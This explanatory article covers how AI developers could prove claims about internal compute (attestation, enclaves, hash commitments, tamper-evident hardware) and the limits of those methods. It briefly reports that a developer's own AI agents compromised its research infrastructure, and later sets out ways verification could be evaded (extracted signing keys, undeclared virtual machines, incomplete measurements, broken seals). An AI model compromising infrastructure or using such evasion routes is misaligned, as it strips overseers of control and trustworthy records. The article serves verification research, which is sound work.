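# Proving how AI developers use their internal compute without revealing models, data or code

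## What would an AI developer have to prove about its internal computing?

Companies that build AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use clusters of many thousands of specialised chips. They use some of the chips to answer customers' questions and the rest for work that customers don't see: training new models, running experiments and, increasingly, running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code with little human help. Computing that a developer does for its own purposes is called internal compute. Outsiders know mostly what developers choose to tell them about it. A small body of research examines whether a developer could prove statements about its internal compute while keeping its models, data and research methods secret.

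### What internal compute is for, and why outsiders ask

Even the size of a developer's internal computing is a matter of estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to reported figures, OpenAI split its computing that year roughly evenly between research and serving customers. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips, because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its machines among the AI lab, cloud customers and other uses.

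Most research computing never leads directly to a product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public. The shares of actual computation may differ from these shares of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often. The OpenAI total is also less certain than the Chinese ones because Epoch AI took it from press reports. Still, someone who knew everything about the training of every model OpenAI released would have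 accounted for perhaps a tenth of its research compute spending that year.

Outsiders' main question about the other nine tenths is whether AI systems are now doing AI research themselves. If they are, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster. Fist, Khan and colleagues worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that progress could then speed up with little warning and catch governments unprepared. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks do not settle the question, because they show what a model can do, while only evidence from inside the companies can show how much it speeds up their work.

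Regulators and governments also have more ordinary reasons to ask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test every new frontier model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing which models exist.

### The figures that developers publish

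In the summer of 2026, after finding that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) includes charts of the chips involved. Some work on Astra, the newest model, continued during the pause, and OpenAI says most of it between 20 July and 6 August tested new safety and security measures. When OpenAI restricted Astra further on 7 August, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent within a week. Other models received about 85 percent of the freed chips, and the total allotted hardly changed.

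OpenAI made these measurements itself and chose the label "testing safety measures". The account may be accurate, but an outsider cannot tell such a test from ordinary training or see whether another cluster was in use at the time.

Anthropic published comparable numbers the same month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj's news report on that post, *AI is now building AI*, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July. Anthropic calculated this figure itself, and the result depends on what counts as safety work and on whether that week was typical. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

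METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has already done a related kind of outside check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with Anthropic's researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An outside assessment like this is much better than a company's blog post. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public must rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's and still can't check it against the data.

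Access of this sort can catch errors. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it noticed that the summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but it would have been hard to find from the summary alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, raised no complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

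### Why developers do not open their logs

Developers have several reasons, some of them good, to refuse the obvious remedy of publishing the records or at least giving them to a regulator.

The most obvious risk of revealing models, data or code is theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. Training data and code are also valuable to a thief, who avoids the cost of producing them.

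Research methods are harder to protect, because a rival can benefit from them without stealing a file. Denain and Wu point out that if nine tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can avoid most of the cost. Even if a job log contained no weights or code, a rival could use the sizes and dates of the runs to work out which ideas the developer tried, which it dropped and which it thought worth repeating on ten times as many chips.

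Anthropic followed this reasoning in its redactions, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

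Fist and colleagues think the concern about helping rivals is manageable. They argue that most leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the general technical trends already, and that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs the commercial harm. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. There is little evidence on how much followers gain by copying. If copying lets them spend less on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research spending than of a leader's. Denain and Wu found that pattern at MiniMax but did not clearly find it at Z.ai. Secrecy plausibly has commercial value, but nobody has measured it well. It also suits the developers, and a company with something embarrassing in its logs would give the same reasons for secrecy as any other company.

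The technical methods aim to give the outsider the answer to one agreed question and nothing more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, in which a developer proves that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount.

### Six claims

Technical papers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Here the prover is always the developer. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or another state. A single job on the chips, such as a training run or a batch of model outputs, is a workload. Almost everything a verifier might want to know about internal compute comes down to one of six claims, or a combination of them. They run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest:

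1. This software ran on this machine.
2. The developer used this much compute.
3. This training run used this code and this data.
4. This workload was of this kind, for example training and not serving customers.
5. AI systems did this share of the research.
6. Nothing else ran.

The claim about software concerns what one machine was running at one time. A processor can sign a report of what it loaded with a secret key it holds, a procedure called attestation. The report doesn't show what data the program received or how long it ran.

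Amounts of compute are harder to prove because they add up over many machines and weeks. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Suppose a verifier knows that a thousand Nvidia H800 chips ran for thirty days. At their rated peak, they could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. No real workload reaches the peak, and Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training achieves around 15 to 35 percent of it, or 3.8 × 10²³ to 9.0 × 10²³ operations. A count of chips and hours therefore leaves an uncertainty of more than a factor of two, so a developer could run a second workload without the verifier detecting it.

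To prove what went into a training run, the developer has to show that particular code and data produced the finished weights. Otherwise it could train on one dataset and show the verifier another.

The kind of workload is simpler to prove in some cases, but reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers. A model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, and it also produces outputs when it serves a customer. An agent that writes code for the developer's own researchers may do exactly the same computation as one that writes code for a paying client, because the arithmetic on the chip doesn't show who requested the work.

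Before a developer could prove what share of its research is done by AI, people would have to agree on how to measure that share. OpenAI reports that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures running time. Anthropic's figure, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, comes from grading tasks. Even if a developer proved every hour of running time, people could still disagree about how much of the research the agents had done.

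Researchers call the last claim completeness. The other five concern workloads that the developer has declared, so proving them doesn't rule out an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues split this problem into accounting for all use of the data centres the verifier knows about and making sure there are no others. Verifying a pause like OpenAI's requires completeness. To prove that it did no reinforcement learning on certain models for two weeks, the company would have to account for what all its chips were doing, including those running work it would prefer to keep confidential.

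A developer could prove a claim about its computing without showing that the claim matters. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier might establish beyond doubt that a model was trained with fewer operations than some limit, and still need a separate argument that models trained below that limit are safe.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Nearly all the methods for proving these claims rely on the same few pieces of cryptography, so it is worth going through them slowly.

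A hash function is a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits whether the input is a single sentence or all of a model's weights. The same input always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the string, or to find two inputs that give the same string.

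This makes a hash useful as a commitment. The developer hands over the hash today and keeps the data. If it reveals the data later, anyone can hash it again and check whether the result matches. But a log entry like "10 January, 512 chips, training" has few enough plausible variants that a verifier could hash them all until one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, which makes guessing impractical.

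Suppose a developer ran eight workloads in January and wrote one log entry for each. It hashes each entry together with a different random number to get eight hashes, h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It hashes those four results in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes those two into a single string, the root. This structure is called a Merkle tree. On 31 January the developer sends the root to the verifier. The root is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the workloads.

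In June the verifier asks for entry 5. The developer hands over the entry, its random number and three hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. The verifier does the following:

- It hashes the entry with its random number to get h5.
- It combines h5 with h6 to get h56, and h56 with h78 to get h5678.
- It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root it has held since January.

If the two match, the developer has not changed entry 5 in the meantime. The other seven entries stay secret. Even for a log of a million entries, the developer would need to send only 20 hashes along with the entry.

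The verifier must choose which entries to open after the developer has committed to the log, so that the developer cannot correct only the entries that will be checked. If 1 percent of a long log is false, a verifier who opens 300 entries at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only one entry in 10,000 is false, the chance drops to about 3 percent. These chances hold only if the verifier can recognise any false entry it opens, which usually takes further evidence.

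A match in June proves that the entry has not changed since January, but not that it was true in January or that no ninth workload was left out of the log. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a partial solution in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on every cable between a cluster and the outside world would hash the traffic as it passes, so the hashes would not come from the developer's log. An auditor could later demand the data behind any of the hashes, and the developer would send it to a closed facility that checks it for compliance without exposing it. The design is still a proposal, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

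A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the developer signs the root and the date in January, it cannot claim in June that the verifier mixed up its files, and the verifier cannot swap in a different root.

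A signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true, so how far it can be trusted depends largely on where the private key is kept. If the key is on a computer in the company's office, the signature is only as trustworthy as the company's word. It may be more trustworthy if the key is inside a chip that signs only what the chip itself has recorded, provided nobody can extract the key. Petrie and colleagues would put the chip in a sealed enclosure that wipes the key at any sign of tampering.

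### Two settings

The standard of evidence depends on who is asking for it. Two situations are common in this field, and they call for quite different levels of suspicion.

In one, a domestic regulator oversees a company. A legislature can give the regulator power to demand documents, send inspectors and fine the company for false statements. At present, Fist and colleagues say, no disclosure requirement in the United States covers the vast majority of the information they would like to see about automated research. The regulator can also seek evidence from third parties such as cloud companies, which have their own records of which machines they rented to whom. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these companies. Both sides can probably agree to trust the same chipmaker. The company's main worry is that its secrets will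 leak to competitors.

In the other case, the two parties are rival states, and most of that support is missing. No court has authority over both. A state that wants to cheat can use its intelligence services and pressure its own companies to help. An inspector from the other side may be trying to learn how the models work. Petrie and colleagues observe that a trusted third party would solve the problem, but that the major powers would struggle to find one they all trusted.

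One state may also fear that the chips contain a hidden way to forge reports, and the other that the checking device is a spying device. Cankaya and colleagues therefore design their system without any processor that both sides have to trust. Passive components split the light in the optical cables, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the system needs by a kind of coin flip. Baker and colleagues set themselves the harder standard of catching a state determined to hide its violations. They conclude that technical verification could eventually work between rivals, but that such a state could probably get round both the chip features and the external devices until research has advanced substantially.

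Evidence that is good enough in one setting can therefore be nearly useless in the other. A report signed by an American chip might satisfy an American regulator about an American company. If the Chinese government received the same report, it would first have to decide whether to trust the American manufacturer that put the signing key in the chip.

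## What does a hardware-signed report prove about the software that ran?

A regulator may want to know whether a developer's server is running an agreed program or a doctored copy. The program's own report can't settle this, because anyone who doctored the program could also make it report that it is the agreed one. Remote attestation instead takes the report from hardware that the program can't control. Cloud companies already rent out machines that support remote attestation.

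### How a chip reports what it loaded

Attestation begins when the machine starts, before any verifier has asked a question. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the AI developer, describes the start-up stage and the signed report that comes out of it. The full exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The machine hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware that starts the hardware up to the program itself. It combines each new hash with the earlier ones in a special register, which software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. Engineers call the final value the measurement.
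2. The verifier sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together, using a private key that stays inside the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature. It also checks a certificate from the chip's maker, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and makes sure that the maker hasn't withdrawn it.
5. The verifier looks for the measurement on its list of approved ones.

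Without the random number, a developer could save a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send the saved report to anyone who asked.

Drawing up the list of approved measurements takes more work than the rest of the exchange. A measurement is a hash, so a verifier can't interpret it without knowing which program produces it. Someone has to read the program's source code, build the program and compute the expected measurement in advance, and repeat this after every update.

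Because of the certificate, every proof depends on the chip's maker. Secret Network's *Trust Model*, which documents a program that checks these reports, lists the keys the program relies on. The program has built-in copies or fingerprints of Intel's and AMD's top-level keys, so nobody can substitute a false one over the network. For Nvidia chips, it accepts verdicts signed by Nvidia's online attestation service. It fetches that service's keys over an ordinary secure web connection, because Nvidia doesn't publish the certificate at the top of the chain. Anyone who uses the program to check a report from an Nvidia chip therefore has to trust Nvidia's web service as well as the chip.

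Attestation would prove little if the developer could change the program in memory after the machine had measured it, so chipmakers combine attestation with isolation. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to it. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and turns off the debugging tools that programmers use to watch or alter a running program. Even the operating system and the machine's administrator should then be unable to see inside the enclave or interfere with it. Companies sell this combination as confidential computing.

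### Processors, accelerators and clusters

Ordinary processors have had enclaves for years. Intel's SGX, an early version, isolates one program at a time. The early designs had too little memory for most machine learning, according to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they have room for much larger programs. Google and Microsoft rent out confidential virtual machines, and Amazon offers its own enclaves, called Nitro.

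However, most AI computation happens on accelerators, which are separate chips. An enclave on the main processor doesn't protect a model's weights if they leave it unencrypted whenever the accelerator needs them. Nvidia's H100 addresses this by extending the enclave to the accelerator. The processor and the H100 encrypt everything they send each other, and the H100 blocks outside access to its memory and can attest to its own state. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider connecting an enclave on the processor to an accelerator without these features, but they warn that this is not fully secure, partly because data passes between the two chips unencrypted.

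Confidential mode seems to slow single accelerators only slightly. In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) trained two language models with and without it, on four machines with one H100 each. With confidential mode on, training was 1 percent slower for the smaller model and about 4 percent slower for the larger one, GPT-2. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), while the largest current models have at least a thousand times as many.

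A model that large has to be spread over many accelerators, and the test didn't cover direct connections between them. In June 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential mode did not support several GPUs working together, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the connections out of their design. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, announced in October 2026 that it intends to extend Nvidia's confidential computing across processors, accelerators and the fast links between them. The plan includes a system of eight Nvidia Rubin chips, which CoreWeave expects to offer before the end of the year. Even if that system works as announced, it would have only a very small fraction of the chips in a cluster that trains a frontier model. There is little public evidence of how well attesting to a whole training run at that scale would work, or what it would cost.

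### Running agreed checks on secret data

Attestation also helps keep data secret, because the data's owner can find out which program will receive it before sending anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use this in a design for running a model on rented machines without revealing the model to the machines' owner.

The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service. When an enclave starts, it creates a temporary key pair and sends the key service an attestation that includes the public key. If the service finds the attestation's measurement on the approved list, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then decrypts the weights and loads the model. Customers can send the enclave encrypted prompts in much the same way, after checking its attestation themselves.

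The program in the enclave contains no secrets of its own, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all the parties to be able to read its source code and check that it won't leak anything. Reading the code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that everyone gets an identical file. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source.

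The Canadian AI company Cohere now sells a service of this general kind. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data while the model processes that data. As Kerner reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026), Cohere also plans to publish the full software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak the data.

A regulator could use the same arrangement to learn something about a secret model. The enclave would run an agreed test instead of answering customers' prompts, and release only the signed result. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for a developer that won't show its weights and an auditor that won't show its test questions. The auditor keeps the questions secret because a developer that knew them could prepare the model for the test.

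In this protocol, the enclave loads a published program and produces a hardware-signed report containing the program's measurement and a new public key. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions for it. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights and the test, and publishes it in a public log. Since the developer can't inspect the auditor's code, the enclave runs that code in a sandbox and releases only one overall result, which gives a hostile auditor little opportunity to extract the weights.

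People who use the model later can ask for a signed statement that the model answering them has the same hash as the audited one. A developer therefore couldn't pass the audit with a harmless model and then use that result for a different model it serves to customers. This protection is weaker for internal compute. If only the developer's staff use a model, they can run it outside the enclave, and there are no outside users to ask for the statement.

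Schnabl and colleagues tested the prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, so they had to run the model on ordinary processors. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), a summarisation task, and ToxicChat (which tests whether users can provoke toxic answers). Speeds and prices are for tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

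| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, Nvidia L40S accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

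The enclave made the model only about 10 percent slower on the same number of cores. Using it cost 2.2 times as much as running without it, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine and couldn't use all of its cores. Most of the expense came from not using an accelerator. At 1.84 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on the L40S. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as an accelerator, but that figure is for the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, their prices give a ratio of about 48.

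They expect an enclave on a suitable accelerator to reduce the overhead to about five times. That estimate may be too high for a model that fits on one chip. Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1 to 4 percent on H100s, although that was for training, not for testing a finished model.

In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, a developer can compress its model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. The auditor then tests the smaller version, and the developer can use the result as evidence about the original. The link between the two files is sound, but the models may behave differently. In the prototype's results, the compressed model scored several points lower on MMLU. If compression also weakened a dangerous ability, an audit of the compressed model could miss it.

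### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement identifies a program. It doesn't record what the program did after it started, and it can't show whether the information the program received was true.

The audit statement is useful only because the enclave includes the hashes of the weights and the test in what it signs. The measurement alone would show that the enclave had started with the right audit software, but not which model it then received. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design their enclave program to load many different models, so its measurement is the same whether it loads a small chatbot or the developer's most powerful system.

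An approved program may also do things that the verifier didn't expect. Imran Siddique of the confidential computing company OPAQUE writes that "an attested application with an approved export function still has that function" (*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, on the blog of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could exploit a bug in the way the program reads incoming data to run other code inside the enclave. A measurement taken at start-up would not change.

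False inputs are a bigger problem for claims about internal compute. If a developer leaves half its training runs out of a log, an attested program will correctly add up the chip-hours for the other half, and the chip will sign that total.

Training raises a further difficulty because the code itself is one of the things the developer wants to hide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to finished models, and anyone can read their enclave program because all the secrets are in the encrypted weights and prompts. A verifier who has only the hash of the training code can check that two runs used the same program, but can't tell what it does. Someone the verifier trusts would have to read the code, or the developer would have to move the secret parts into encrypted settings and leave only a general-purpose program for inspection.

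Companies have tried to extend attestation to training. Mithril Security's AICert would issue certificates linking a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. It was still under development and unsuitable for production use as of August 2025, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

### Signing each step of training

Guo and colleagues argue that attestation at start-up is the wrong basis for claims about training. They study federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals with patient records, train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them and sends out a new version for the next round.

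One of their objections is that a report signed at start-up covers the program that a participant loaded, but a claim about a finished model depends on what happened over many rounds of training. If the hospital promised to remove personal details from its data but skipped this step in round 40, the start-up report would look the same. The data may not be available when the enclave starts, so the report usually doesn't include a hash of it.

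Another objection is that ordinary enclaves can't prove anything unless they can keep secrets. Enclave software often holds keys that it uses to sign reports or identify itself to the other party. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect clues such as patterns of memory use. An attacker who obtains one of these keys can pose as the enclave and forge evidence.

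To avoid this, Guo and colleagues propose what they call an exclave. The hardware stops anyone from changing the program or its data but doesn't stop the machine's owner from reading them. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor where ordinary software can't reach it.

Each time a program in an exclave finishes a step, the security processor signs a record that contains the hash of the program and the hashes of everything that went in and came out. For one round at the hospital, the records might look like this:

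- The training program took in shared model A and dataset D and produced model B.
- The privacy program took in B, added random noise to hide individual patients and produced C.
- The coordinator's programs took in C and the other participants' models and produced shared model E, the starting point for the next round.

An auditor joins the records wherever the output of one step has the same hash as the input of another, producing a graph that leads from the finished model back to the data. If someone altered C on its way to the coordinator, the hashes don't match and the graph has a gap. If the hospital skipped the privacy program, the graph leads straight from training to the coordinator. The dataset's hash is the root of a Merkle tree combined with a random number. If the dataset changes between rounds, so does this hash, and the auditor can detect the change without seeing the data.

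The auditor can also confirm that the training data came from an approved cleaning program. In the experiments, a program that removed toxic text took 257 seconds to clean one participant's dataset, adding 2 percent to GPT-2's training time. The auditor still has to judge whether the cleaning program works well. Guo and colleagues don't try to detect harmful data already in the dataset before training began.

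Across six small models, training with the whole system was less than 12 percent slower than ordinary training. For a simulated job with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, the auditor's computer checked the records in 19 seconds and needed 162 megabytes of storage. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, but hashing took about 0.7 seconds per gigabyte on a small virtual machine. At that speed, hashing two terabytes of weights would take about 23 minutes, so a large developer would have to spread the hashing over many machines or record fewer steps.

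Guo and colleagues got these results from a close imitation of an exclave, because a real one requires changes to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make. They used a software substitute for the security processor and accept that it is slightly less secure. They also assume that nobody extracts keys by physically attacking the chips, which is harder to defend when a developer owns the machines.

Still, the approach suits a single developer quite well. Guo and colleagues allow for all the participants colluding, so the auditor doesn't need any of them to be honest. The lack of secrecy matters little when the developer processes its own data on its own machines. It would matter in an audit like Schnabl and colleagues', because the developer could read the auditor's questions.

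A signed record proves that a step took place at least once, so the graph can show how the developer made a particular model. The graph can't prove that it is complete, because a second model trained without records wouldn't appear in it. OPAQUE (2026) describes its TRACE as a record of what AI agents ran and which tools they used. TRACE also relies on evidence signed while the software is running.

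### What has run on real chips

People can test attestation software without a secure chip, so it is easy to overestimate how much of this works on real hardware. One example is OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard released in September 2026 for developers that want to let customers run a model on the customers' own machines without letting them copy it.

The developer encrypts the weights and attaches a manifest, a signed file that lists the measurements of the software allowed to decrypt them. A key server checks the attestation from the processor and, if the manifest requires it, from the accelerator. It then releases the decryption key to the enclave, much as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The enclave must renew its permission at regular intervals or stop running the model and wipe the key.

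OPAQUE says it has run this exchange in its own testing on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft and Google, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

The public demonstration does much less, with no enclave, no weights and only a placeholder key. Siddique ran it for his post with two requests, one with the approved measurement and one with the measurement of altered software. The key server released the key for the first and refused the second, but the program had made up the attestation evidence for both. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but the suite uses artificial certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the accelerator's report. These tests are useful evidence that the server makes the right decision when it receives a given report, but not that the hardware keeps the weights secret.

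In principle, a regulator could use the same kind of lock on a developer, by requiring that a model's weights be decrypted only inside an approved program that records how the developer uses them. But the developer trained the model, and as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists outside the enclave unless the final stages of training took place inside one. The lock would work only if the developer destroyed every such copy, which the regulator would have to verify, or had trained the model in an enclave.

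Using genuine chips doesn't help if an attacker has extracted a signing key. Signatures made with that key look as valid as those from a genuine enclave, according to Help Net Security.

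## Can the chips and their keys be trusted when the developer owns the machines?

Chipmakers designed enclaves to protect customers from the software of the operator whose machines they rent. Customers rely mostly on the operator to stop people from opening the machines. The operator locks the doors, hires the guards and would lose customers if its technicians tampered with the servers.

These roles change when a developer has to prove something about its own computing. The data belongs to the developer, so nobody needs to hide it from the developer. The main secret is now the chip's signing key, which the chip has to protect from the company that owns it. That company also employs the guards, and it can work on a chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes. Attackers can also test their methods in secret on copies of the equipment and touch the real system only when the attack works reliably,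 as Naci Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so they would usually need a cloud company's help to attack the chips. Google, however, owns data centres and designs many of its own AI chips. If Google DeepMind used those chips to prove a claim, the developer and the chipmaker would be the same company.

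Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial enclaves, though the makers had mostly not promised to prevent such attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, reports that confidential computing generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the security features of Nvidia's H100 don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack either. Nvidia designed them for clouds in which several customers share hardware.

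### What a stolen key is worth

Someone who has a chip's key can in principle forge its reports without having the chip, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a MIRI fellowship. The verifier's fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign that too. The chipmaker can withdraw the key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and a developer that extracted a key from its own chip would have no reason to disclose it.

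The damage a stolen key can do depends on the developer's claim. If the developer says that a secret model passed a safety test in an enclave, the verifier may be relying on a single signature, and the developer could use one stolen key to fake the score. A claim about a cluster's total compute is harder to fake if the verifier has a list of the chips and expects a separate report from each, because one stolen key would then hide the work of only one chip.

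Ansari argues that physical attacks don't scale, because opening thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state. But a developer might need to open only hundreds. Gloria Z estimates that 100 chips, or 1 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That total is the strict limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI. The assumed speed is close to an H100's rated peak, which real training doesn't reach. At the 15 to 35 percent of peak that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training, the developer would need roughly 330 to 770 chips. Extracting that many keys would take a great deal of work, but less than the attack Ansari considers implausible.

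Some ways to cheat don't require opening a chip. Gloria Z thinks the most likely failure may be a measurement that omits something important, such as a setting that changes what the program does. The security company Trail of Bits found such omissions to be a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's system for private AI. A developer could also start a second virtual machine beside the attested one and run a different model there without monitoring. The hardware isolates the two, so the attested machine could not detect the other.

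### Guards, seals and a second processor

The most direct remedy is never to leave the developer's staff alone with the chips. In Cankaya's design, cameras, sensors or guards record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors also check a random sample of the components the verification depends on. The developer may reasonably fear that an inspector will steal secrets, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

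Ansari considers inspection of data centres possible today, but it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Stricter versions are further off. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level combines short-notice visits, attestation, continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips to see what is inside them. They don't yet consider that level technically or organisationally feasible.

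Seals and tamper-evident enclosures can reduce the need for constant watching, because they show whether someone has opened a device. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for international agreements and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under this standard, a state might successfully attack its own chips, but it would leave evidence for inspectors to find later. Inspectors still have to check the seals, so a developer that broke one the day after an inspection could sign forged reports until the next inspection. Cankaya considers seals a useful extra layer, but doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable attacker in the near future.

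Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which goes further by making the chip respond to an attack. They would enclose each AI chip with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything else. The guarantee processor can read the instructions and data that go in and out, and some of the AI chip's internal state. It encrypts and signs what leaves the enclosure. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can combine their records to support a claim about a whole training run.

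If a sensor detects an attempt to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It can also blow fuses in the AI chip to disable it permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Besides reporting, the guarantee processor could enforce rules. For example, it could refuse to continue a training run above an agreed size unless the developer had included certain safety features. The rules would be in software that can be updated. To make sure owners install security fixes, the processor could block the AI chip unless this software was updated at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. Whoever approves the updates would have considerable power, since they could change what the processor checks. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, with options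 ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states that must agree.

According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured such a device or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop mechanisms of this kind, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. The whole process would therefore take about five and a half to eight years. There is no published estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

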